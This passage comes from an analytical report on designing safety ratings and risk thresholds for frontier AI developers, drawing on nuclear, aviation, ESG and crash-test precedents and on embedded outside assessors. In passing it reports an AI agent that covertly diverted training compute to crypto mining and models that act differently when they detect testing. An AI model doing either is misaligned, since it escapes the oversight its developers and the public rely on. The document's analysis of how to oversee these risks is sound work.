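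*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes two limits that British nuclear regulators use. A plant's risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million per year. Between those limits, an operator typically has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

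In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals based on the risks people already face, as its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes. For people living near a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death from all other accidents, with a similar goal for cancer. If other accidents kill 50 in every 100,000 people a year, the limit for the reactor is 1 in 2 million a year. The NRC also proposed a guideline of less than 1 in a million per reactor-year for a large release of radioactive material, and its advisory committee recommended less than 1 in 10,000 for a core melt. A country with 100 reactors that just met the core-melt figure would expect a core melt about once a century.

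These goals don't allow a reactor to pose more risk when other reactors become less safe. However, comparison played a part in choosing the numbers. The NRC wanted nuclear power to pose no more risk to society than other viable ways of generating electricity. In 1980 its advisory committee proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths per 10 billion kilowatt-hours. The committee estimated that pollution from coal killed between 10 and 200 people for the same amount of electricity. This seems a reasonable use of comparison, because coal was another way to get the same benefit, and the limit would stay at 10 even if coal plants became dirtier.

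A rater can't simply copy the right risk limit from another industry, though. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the limits that regulators apply to accidents killing 1,000 people. The limits ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, a 100,000-fold difference.

Regulators don't rely on these numbers alone. The FAA treats its figures as guidance and warns that a calculation by itself is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable. It also wants manufacturers to show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. The NRC concluded in 1990 that its estimates were still too uncertain for such figures to serve as licensing standards, and later told its staff to make clear that safety goals are "goals" and not limits.

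### The best developer can be a hundred times over the limit

Suppose a rater decides that no AI developer may run a risk above 1 in 10,000 per year of causing a catastrophe that kills a million people or more. One developer has a yearly risk of 1%, and its four competitors are at 5%. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Yearly risk | Compared with the limit | Chance of a catastrophe within 30 years |
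|---|---|---|---|
| The safest developer | 1% | 100 times | 26% |
| Each of its competitors | 5% | 500 times | 79% |
| A developer exactly at the limit | 0.01% | Equal | 0.3% |

On a peer-relative scale, the safest of the five developers gets the top grade. It is much safer than the others, and someone who had to choose one of them should choose it. But it would have to become a hundred times safer to meet the limit.

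Even 1 in 10,000 may be far too lenient. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive, a developer with exactly that yearly risk would cause 800,000 deaths a year on average. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the AI Safety Index's reviewers, has asked developers for proof that they can keep the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. That is 100 times stricter than the NRC's guideline for a large release, which makes sense if losing control could be much worse than any reactor accident. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute has asked developers to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system before they build one. A rater would still have to decide how high that probability may be.

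Limits for single developers also add up. If nine developers each run a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁹ ≈ 0.0009

or about 9 in 10,000. Every developer passes, while the public faces nine times the risk that the rater considered acceptable for one company. The rater could set the limit for the whole industry instead and give each developer a ninth of it, about 1 in 90,000. But if a tenth developer then appeared, everyone's share would fall to 1 in 100,000, and a company could fail because of a newcomer. It would be better to assume a number of developers in advance, say 20, and give each one 1 in 200,000. Aviation regulators do something similar when they assume 100 dangerous failures per aircraft.

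The same problem arises within a company, because a developer that meets separate limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control could still run too large a risk overall. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches. Regulators used to set separate risk limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the sum of the old limits.

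The rater also has to say which harms count. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit covering harm within 12 months would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to make. For dangers that exist without AI, they would usually count only the increase AI causes. They would measure it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. They also warn against counting competitors' expected models as part of the existing danger, since that could excuse recklessness by every developer.

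### Can anyone tell whether a developer meets a limit?

Developers have mostly not said how much risk they accept. Stelling and colleagues studied twelve safety frameworks and scored every company below 25% for defining its risk tolerance. Many frameworks use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company that states no tolerance still accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, but outsiders have to guess how much from its safeguards. They also have no baseline for telling when the company starts to accept more.

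If a developer did state a risk tolerance, nobody could reliably check whether the developer kept to it. Koessler and colleagues list several reasons. There have been few past incidents to learn from, and researchers have a poor understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in society. Risk estimates therefore depend heavily on expert judgment.

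Suppose five experts put a developer's yearly risk at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The middle estimate is 0.1%, ten times the invented limit of 0.01%. The average is 2.2%, about 220 times the limit. The NRC uses averages for its safety goals, but here the average comes almost entirely from the most worried expert, and without that person it would drop to 0.28%. A rater would be silly to publish any of these numbers as the developer's risk, but it could fairly say that the developer hasn't shown it meets the limit, since three of the five experts think it doesn't. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the FAA does with aircraft manufacturers.

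Developers also have a reason to produce low estimates if a high one could stop a release. Koessler and colleagues suggest breaking a danger into steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, and asking different people to estimate each step. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily aim for a particular total. But small biases multiply across steps. If an attack has five steps that each succeed 25% of the time, the attack succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If each assessor is a little optimistic and says 20%, the estimate drops to about once in 3,000. A rater should therefore want a separate assessor for each step, and none who work for the developer.

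Because the estimates are so poor, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits mainly to help choose capability thresholds, the abilities at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Experts might conclude that a model able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus would exceed the limit if anyone could use it freely. The rater can then check whether the developer tests for that ability and has safeguards ready. A threshold set this way is much easier to check than a probability and, unlike one the developer picked for itself, is based on a stated level of risk. For now, Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform such decisions but not determine them. They think regulators are the most legitimate choice to set the limits, though they encourage companies to start experimenting.

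Some of this uncertainty would matter less if raters could look at harm that has already happened.

### What a rater can count

The Future of Life Institute added an indicator on major safety incidents to the summer 2026 edition of its index. It covers both the harm and the company's response. The evidence varies a lot in strength:

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
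| Jury finding | $375 million against Meta over children's safety | How much of it concerned AI |
| Settlement | A case against Character.AI and Google over the suicide of a 14-year-old who used a Character.AI chatbot | Whether either company was at fault |
| Allegation in a lawsuit | Parents say that ChatGPT contributed to their 16-year-old son's suicide and that OpenAI had removed safeguards | Whether the allegations are true |
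| Company's own report | Anthropic says that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about thirty targets and got into a few | How many similar attacks other companies missed or kept quiet |

A rater who added up such cases would treat an accusation like a proven failure and would punish companies for reporting misuse. The rater could instead count only court findings and independently confirmed incidents as harm, and give credit for disclosure elsewhere in the rating. The drawback is that a court may take years to reach a verdict, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

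It can also be hard to tell what a model caused. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation after alleging that ChatGPT had given significant advice to a gunman before a shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had provided factual information widely available on the internet. Koessler and colleagues mention the usual legal test of whether the harm would have happened without the model. Someone with a search engine might have done the same thing, and nobody can rerun the event to check.

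A company's response to warning signs is often easier to judge than whether its product contributed to harm. An 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in 2026. According to reports cited by the Future of Life Institute, twelve OpenAI employees had flagged the attacker's conversations as a sign of imminent danger and recommended telling the police. OpenAI banned the account eight months before the attack but allegedly chose not to notify them, and the attacker opened a second account. OpenAI's chief executive apologised after the attack, and the company made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible. Even if ChatGPT made no difference to the attack, a rater can ask whether OpenAI had a good rule for handling such warnings and followed it.

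Another choice is whether to count harm per user or in total. If one developer has a billion users and 50 confirmed serious incidents in a year, and another has 10 million users and 5 incidents, the first has ten times as many incidents in total but a tenth as many per user.

| | Larger developer | Smaller developer |
|---|---|---|
| Total incidents | 50 | 5 |
| Incidents per million users | 0.05 | 0.5 |

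The smaller developer's product is ten times as dangerous to the average user, but the larger developer does ten times as much harm in total. The rate is more useful to a parent choosing a chatbot, and the total is more useful to a government deciding where to send its inspectors. A rate can also hide growing harm, as emissions per dollar of revenue can in an ESG rating. If the larger developer doubled its users and kept the same rate, its incidents would rise from 50 to 100. Dividing by the number of users also makes little sense for harm to people who never used the product, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

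Many harms don't appear in such counts. The Future of Life Institute concedes that its evidence probably understates current harm, because effects such as users' loss of independent thinking are hard to measure or to attribute to one company.

### Why a clean record says little about catastrophes

If a developer's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe stays the same, the chance that it gets through *n* years without one is

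(1 − yearly risk)ⁿ

For five years, this gives:

| Yearly risk | Chance of five years without a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.95% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 5% | 77% |

All three developers would probably have a clean record, although one of them is 500 times as dangerous as another. At 95% confidence, five clean years rule out only a yearly risk above 45%. Showing from its record alone that a developer's yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean years. Developers also keep releasing more capable models, so a good record with last year's model may not apply to the next one.

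Small incidents can be more informative than large ones, and Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on them and on near misses. The Future of Life Institute describes an AI agent that quietly diverted some of Alibaba's computing power to mining cryptocurrency during training. The damage was minor, but it is worrying that the system did something nobody had asked for and that a firewall caught it before the research team did. An overdose after bad medical advice from a chatbot does far more harm, yet it may be weaker evidence of whether the developer could lose control of a model. So a rater should keep a score for past harm separate from a judgment about catastrophic risk, and a good result on one shouldn't make up for a bad result on the other.

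### Excluding an activity whatever the company's conduct

Some investors refuse to own certain businesses at all. Similarly, the S&P 500 ESG Index has a written rule that excludes tobacco producers regardless of their ESG scores.

Many people want to treat superintelligence in a similar way. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the Future of Life Institute organised a statement on the subject, published on 22 October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories want governments to prohibit its development, and to lift the prohibition only once scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. They include the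 AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and political opposites such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. By the end of October, the Future of Life Institute had counted almost 65,000 signatures.

The signatories describe it differently. One wrote in Asia Times that it calls for a global ban, unlike a 2023 letter that requested a temporary pause. Russell, whom Hardin quotes, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. These descriptions are compatible, since the prohibition would have no end date but could be lifted if certain conditions were met.

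The statement is about what governments should allow, but one can turn it into an argument about ratings:

1. A superintelligent system that its developer couldn't control might cause irreversible harm to everyone.
2. Nobody has yet shown how to control such a system.
3. Good conduct in other areas, such as protecting whistleblowers, doesn't make up for that.
4. So a developer that builds one before anyone can show that it is controllable should fail, whatever its other scores.

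The third step is the strongest. If a company plans to do something that could kill everyone, it would be odd to raise its grade for publishing its models' instructions. The first two steps are claims about the world, and people who reject them will reject the conclusion.

Even the Future of Life Institute doesn't apply such a rule in its index. Endorsing the statement is one of 37 indicators, and one of ten in the domain on information sharing. If a reviewer weighted those ten equally, it would make up about 1.7% of the overall grade. Of the nine developers' leaders, only Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed. Z.ai still got a D- overall, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where only a few staff members had signed, took the top three places. These results may still be consistent, because signing a statement doesn't stop a company from building anything, and a rule against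 an activity should be based on what the company does.

The activity is harder to define for AI than for tobacco. A fund can check how much revenue a company gets from cigarettes, but nobody earns revenue from superintelligence before it exists. A rater could go by companies' stated goals, but then a company could pass by keeping quiet about its plans. The computing power used in training is easier to measure, and the EU's AI Act uses it to identify models that may need extra scrutiny, but Koessler and colleagues consider it too imprecise for deciding what may go ahead. A workable rule would probably combine a test of abilities with a requirement for evidence. For example, a developer could fail if it continues training a model that can already do most of the work of the developer's researchers before an independent panel has agreed that the developer can control the result.

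### Benefits, disputed risk and a rating that fails everyone

One objection is that cigarettes have few benefits, whereas superintelligence might cure diseases and make people much richer. Koessler and colleagues accept that larger benefits can justify a higher limit on risk. Several signatories answer that narrower AI tools could provide most of the benefits, which may be true but is hard to know in advance. They can also say that a conditional prohibition only delays the benefits, but some people might die during the delay from diseases that superintelligence could have cured.

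It is also difficult to weigh benefits against risks fairly. Shipping regulators have tried to calculate how much benefit should outweigh the risk of one death, using company revenue to measure benefit. Under such a rule, an AI developer with ten times another's revenue could run ten times the risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue also misses much of the value of scientific discoveries. The rule could therefore be too lenient towards a popular chatbot and too strict towards a research tool.

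Another objection is that experts disagree about the danger. Many put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, while others think it is far lower. This disagreement matters less if the limit is strict. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, someone who thinks building superintelligence carries a 0.1% risk of killing everyone still thinks the risk is ten times too high. The objection still holds for people who think the risk is negligible, or who think waiting is more dangerous because a less careful developer or an authoritarian state would build it first. A rater who excludes developers for building superintelligence is rejecting both views and should say so.

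The most practical objection is that the verdict would no longer distinguish careful developers from careless ones. If all the leading developers are trying to build superintelligence, they all fail, and none can improve its result by testing more thoroughly. Edmans and colleagues saw the same problem with refusing to own any polluter, and suggested excluding businesses that are hard to make less harmful. If better safety work could make superintelligence a hundred times less dangerous, a rating should reward that work. But if nobody can control such a system, differences between developers matter much less, because even a careful developer's superintelligence would escape control.

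The rule could also pass a careless developer because its models are too weak to come near superintelligence, even if it has no safety framework. A rater can therefore use exclusion to identify something a developer must not do, but still needs the other benchmarks to judge how good the remaining developers are.

### Military use as a test case

Investors have long excluded makers of certain weapons, so military use seems a natural candidate for exclusion. The Future of Life Institute made it an indicator in its summer 2026 index, arguing that failures could cost lives and that defence contracts can reward speed over safety. OpenAI, Google and Meta all dropped or relaxed restrictions on military work between January 2024 and February 2025. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

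Different rules give very different results:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Fail every developer that seeks military work | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral fail. The result for the three Chinese companies depends on disputed American allegations. |
| Fail every developer that doesn't rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | Anthropic passes if its contracts match its public position. A rater would have to read the others' contracts. |
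| Mark developers down for unlawful deaths that their models helped to cause | A rater would need investigators to establish what the models did. |

Meeting the second rule can hurt a developer. In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's request to use its models for any lawful purpose and insisted on the two limits. The Pentagon then labelled it a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American company, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI made a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, and after public criticism it added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It says its safeguards also prevent its models from being used to power autonomous weapons. Google says AI shouldn't be used for such weapons "without appropriate human oversight", which could allow weapons with some oversight.

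On a peer-relative scale, Anthropic would probably do well here because it gave up more than its competitors to keep its limits, but under the first rule it fails along with them. Neither result shows whether the limits are enough. The *Washington Post* has suggested that the US military may have used Claude in choosing targets for a strike that hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 and killed at least 175 people. When the institute finished collecting evidence in June, Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied this, and the military was still investigating. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use didn't violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision. If the reports are right, a developer can keep to a rule against fully autonomous weapons and still contribute to a disaster.

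The index also shows that reviewers without a written rule can apply a standard unevenly. They explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, although five other companies in the index were seeking defence partnerships. Anthropic still got the highest grade for current harms, a B-, so the criticism may not have lowered its score much. But a reviewer who objects to military work should apply the objection to every company that does it.

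Models with public weights make this harder, because their developers can't choose who uses them. In February 2025 the Chinese state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's technology. Norinco could have downloaded a DeepSeek model without asking, though an American official has claimed that DeepSeek gave China's military more than access to its public models. A rule against military contracts wouldn't cover such a download, while a rule against any military use would fail almost every developer that publishes a capable model.

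People also disagree about whether military work is wrong. Anthropic and Google both argue that democracies need advanced AI to defend themselves, and a reader who agrees may count a defence contract in a company's favour. Superintelligence is different because it would threaten supporters and opponents alike if its developer lost control. It therefore seems better for a safety rating to fail developers only for specific dangerous uses, such as weapons that choose and attack targets without human approval, and to list their other military work separately. Readers who object to all military work can then exclude those companies.

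## Combining the scores and publishing the rating

Averaging scores can produce a misleading rating even when a rater judges every part of a developer's safety work against a fixed standard, because good results in one area can hide a failure in another. Anthropic would have kept its C+ in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index even if the reviewers had given it zero for existential safety.

### What an average can hide

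The Future of Life Institute's overall score is the average of six domain scores. Anthropic's letters were C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, which in numbers gives

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

The institute published 2.66, probably because it averaged the exact domain scores, which are rounded down to get the letters. A domain score of 2.6, for instance, would appear as a C+ and count as only 2.3 in the sum above. Averaging the letters gives less than the published score for all nine companies.

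Other ways of combining the same letters give quite different results:

| Company | Average of six domains | Average without existential safety | Lowest domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 (C+) | 2.80 (B-) | 1.3 (D+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.26 (C) | 1.3 (D+) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 (C-) | 2.14 (C) | 1.0 (D) |
| Meta | 1.05 (D) | 1.26 (D) | 0 (F) |

Anthropic's overall grade would rise to a B- if existential safety were left out, or if a seventh, easier domain were added in which it got an A. A zero for existential safety would have lowered its published overall score only from 2.66 to about 2.4, which is still a C+. A company with straight As in the other five domains and an F in existential safety would get a B+, although the institute describes an F as meaning that the company has nothing credible to show.

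The lowest-domain rule prevents this but discards most of the other information. Under it, Anthropic and OpenAI tie, and the six companies below Google DeepMind all get an F, so the rating wouldn't distinguish Meta from Mistral. A geometric mean, which multiplies the six numbers and takes the sixth root, is one compromise. It barely penalizes a D+, since Anthropic still gets 2.45, only slightly less than its plain average. But it penalizes an F too heavily, because a single F reduces a company's whole score to zero.

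Averages also hide disagreement. If one reviewer gives a company a B in a domain and another gives it an F, the average is 1.5, a D+, which is the same letter it would get if both reviewers had given it a D+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, but it could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming the reviewers.

### When one failure should be enough

Averaging makes sense when one good practice can partly replace another. For example, a developer that publishes a detailed description of how its model should behave has told the public a good deal, even if it doesn't publish the standing instructions it gives the model. Must-pass requirements make sense when a single failure is enough to cause the harm. For example, excellent whistleblower protection does not stop a thief from copying a dangerous model.

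Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars in Europe, combines the two methods. A car earns points in several areas, but each star level also requires a minimum score in every area, so good protection for the driver can't make up for very poor protection of pedestrians.

The drawback of must-pass requirements is that they magnify the rater's mistakes. Suppose a developer deserves to pass, but the rater has a 10% chance of wrongly failing it on each requirement. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful failure is

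1 − 0.9ⁿ

for *n* requirements. That is 19% with two requirements and 47% with six. An average works the other way, because independent mistakes partly cancel out. So a rater should have few must-pass requirements, and should choose ones that it can check reliably.

A workable rule would fail any developer that misses a must-pass requirement, compare the others' averages with the cut-off score, and publish every developer's average. If the Future of Life Institute had required at least a C in existential safety, all nine companies would have failed, but their published averages would still have shown that Anthropic was well ahead of Mistral. A less strict rule would cap the overall grade at one full letter above the weakest domain. The company with five As and an F would get a D instead of a B+, and Anthropic would keep its C+.

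### Keeping the scale fixed and resetting it openly

The EU's energy label for household appliances shows what happens when a scale stays fixed for a long time. It originally ran from A to G. As appliances improved, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++, until an A+ fridge could be one of the least efficient on sale. In March 2021 the EU returned to an A to G scale for fridges, washing machines and some other products, and made the new A so strict that hardly anything qualified at first. A fridge rated A+++ on the old scale could be rated B or worse on the new one, even though its electricity use hadn't changed.

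The EU reset its label because too many products had reached the top, which was sensible for a label that helps people choose between fridges. A safety rater who reset a scale for that reason would be bringing back peer comparison. A better reason to reset a safety scale is new evidence about danger, such as the discovery that models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. If every developer passes and the standard is still adequate, the rater should leave the scale unchanged.

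Euro NCAP makes its tests stricter from time to time, so it attaches a year to each rating. The Fiat Punto got five stars in 2005 and none when Euro NCAP tested it again in 2017, although Fiat was still selling essentially the same design. The two ratings don't contradict each other as long as buyers see the dates. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes Euro NCAP as a precedent for testing AI models, noting that the programme has published independent ratings since 1997 and that carmakers take part voluntarily.

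A date alone doesn't show how much of a change comes from the new standard. For that, the rater has to score the old evidence again:

change in score = (old evidence, new standard − old evidence, old standard) + (new evidence − old evidence, both under the new standard)

Suppose a developer scored 66% last year and scores 56% this year under a stricter standard. Last year's evidence would have earned 52% under the new standard. The change in standard therefore lowered the score by 14 points, and the developer's improvement raised it by 4. Someone who saw only the drop from 66% to 56% would conclude that the developer's safety had got worse.

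### What ESG raters have to disclose in the EU

Since 2 July 2026, the European Union's regulation has required raters to state whether an ESG rating is absolute or relative. The annex that sets out this duty also requires them to publish their data sources, the limits of their methods, their main conflicts of interest and the industry classification they use, from which readers can identify at least part of the peer group. If a rating combines environmental, social and governance scores, the rater must publish the weight of each, though the regulation's preamble says separate ratings would be better. When a change of method changes a company's rating, the rater must explain this to its users and to the company.

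Existing raters had to notify ESMA, their supervisor, by 2 August and apply for authorisation or recognition within four months of 2 July, or stop operating. Those that apply may keep operating until ESMA decides. Small raters had until 2 November to notify ESMA and can temporarily use a lighter regime. ESMA can demand information, inspect a rater's offices and impose fines. Its *Final Report on Technical Standards under ESG Rating Regulation* (2025) includes draft standards that add detail to the disclosure rules.

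Raters have to state on their websites and in a central EU database whether a rating is relative. The main weakness is that a person who sees an "AAA" in a news article may never learn that it is relative. An AI rater could do better by printing "relative" next to the grade.

Two other EU rules would be useful for AI scorecards. A rated company can see the data behind its rating and point out factual errors, but it may not influence the method or the result. A rater also can't sell consulting from the same legal entity. A similar rule for AI raters might have prevented SaferAI from both helping to write G42's safety framework and scoring it, at least within one organisation. The regulation exempts nonprofits that publish free, non-commercial ratings, but according to its preamble, they should still try to follow the transparency requirements.

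### The dispute over MSCI's committee

A rating may not follow its published formula if someone can change the result afterwards. *The Traffic Light Effect in ESG Ratings*, a 2026 working paper by Florian Berg and three colleagues, examines the committee that reviews some of MSCI's ratings. According to MSCI's summary, the paper contends that the committee overrides rating changes produced by the model, and suggests that it does so to stay close to competitors' ratings and to spare investors the cost of trading shares when a rating changes. Part of the evidence is "bunching", an unusual number of companies just on one side of the boundary between two letter ratings. This pattern would appear if the committee stopped companies from crossing the boundary.

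MSCI rejected the claims in May 2026, saying the researchers had not accurately reproduced its scores for the years they studied, 2014 to 2022, partly because they overlooked a change of method in 2020. It said that its analysts can't see competitors' scores and that the committee reviews changes only in limited, defined cases. MSCI discloses the committee's adjustments and lets clients see the unadjusted scores.

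The objection about reproducing the scores is serious, because anyone who gets the model's result wrong will see overrides that never happened. Some of MSCI's other points are weaker. MSCI shows that its scores had no systematic bunching in April 2026, but this doesn't settle what happened before 2023, and MSCI adds that it has fixed such patterns "where historical patterns occurred". It also argues that systematic suppression wouldn't fit with at least 25% of its ratings changing every year. But that figure doesn't show how many changes the committee blocked. If the model's results implied changes to 35% of ratings and the committee blocked some of them, 25% could still change.

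If MSCI published all its pre-adjustment scores, outside researchers could settle most of this. An AI rater should publish its own from the start. Overrides can be reasonable, for example when news breaks after the rater finishes collecting evidence, but readers should be able to see the original score, the new one and the reason for the change.

### When developers control the evidence

The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims independently and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling a company that does little from one that discloses little.

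A rater can at least show how much a score depends on missing information. Suppose a standard has ten equally weighted criteria, and a developer averages 70% on eight of them but discloses nothing about the other two. Its score is 56% if the rater counts both as zero, and 76% if it assumes both are perfect. If the cut-off is 70%, whether the developer passes depends on the two undisclosed criteria. If the burden of proof is on the developer, it fails for now and has a reason to disclose more. The rater should publish both figures, because readers who see only the 56% could mistake secrecy for proven carelessness.

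Comparing several scorecards is of limited help because they share sources. The Future of Life Institute grades safety frameworks using SaferAI's list of indicators and draws on the evidence SaferAI collected. It also builds on AI Lab Watch for its safety research grades. The institute's reviewers do their own grading, but they may well miss anything SaferAI missed in a framework.

### Outside assessors and what they can publish

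Developers have recently started to let outside assessors see more. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard confidentiality agreement, and its post disclosed at the top that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it (METR, 2026). A favourable report published on those terms is weak evidence, because readers can't know whether OpenAI would have approved an unfavourable one.

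On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". Its six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to redact sensitive information.

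METR published two reports in November that show how this works. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So METR can publicly disagree with Anthropic on an important question. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is less encouraging. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence removed.

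Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers move faster. That could be a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgment. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards that way, because the science of losing control of AI is too young to have settled methods for an evaluator to apply. The redacted evidence seems to support this. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have reached a different conclusion from it.

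OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms in unusual detail. Its staff will have six weeks with a few models and selected internal tests, which Transluce says is not comparable to an employee's access. OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. It takes no payment, and its full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

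The ban on publishing results about internal models is probably the most important limit for a rater. A developer's most capable model may be unreleased, and a public report that covers only released models can't show whether that model is under control.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the deal. One limit, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), is that the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, and that talking to staff matters because "they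 tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the voluntary programme but finds that it falls short of Altman's promise.

Anthropic would probably rank first on access, but it would fail a fixed requirement that readers can see the main evidence behind an assessor's conclusions, at least for the November assessment. A rater can still use METR's conclusions, which are better evidence than Anthropic's own statements, but should label them as conclusions that outsiders can't check. The rater also has to avoid punishing openness. Assessors will find more problems at a developer that lets them in, so a developer that lets nobody in should get no credit for having no reported problems.

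### A specimen label

This label is for an invented developer, and uses the invented scores from above.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | **Does not meet the standard** |
| Must-pass requirements | Failed 1 of 3: no outside test of its protection against theft |
| Score | 56% (76% if everything undisclosed were perfect) |
| Cut-off | 70% (individual experts' estimates: 60% to 80%) |
| Weakest domain | Preventing loss of control, 20% |
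| Type of rating | Absolute. Other developers' results can't change the score |
| Standard | Version 2, published in full with the reasons for each score |
| What it covers | Practices for preventing catastrophes, not harm already done |
| Change since last year | +4 points for conduct, −14 for the stricter standard |
| Evidence, by share of the total weight | Public and checkable 50%, outside assessors 20%, developer's unverified statements 10%, undisclosed 20% |
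| Redactions | The developer removed evidence that the assessors considered important in one domain |
| Overrides | None |
| Rater's interests | No money from any rated developer, and no advice to them |
| Evidence collected until | 1 November 2026 |
| Valid until | 1 May 2027, or until the developer changes its safety framework or releases a more capable model |
| Rank, for comparison only | 1st of 9. The nine developers had the most capable models in October 2026 |

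The rank comes last because it matters mainly to people who have to choose one of the nine. The rater should also write the one line it wants to see in headlines and social media posts: "Fails the safety standard with 56%; the pass mark is 70%."
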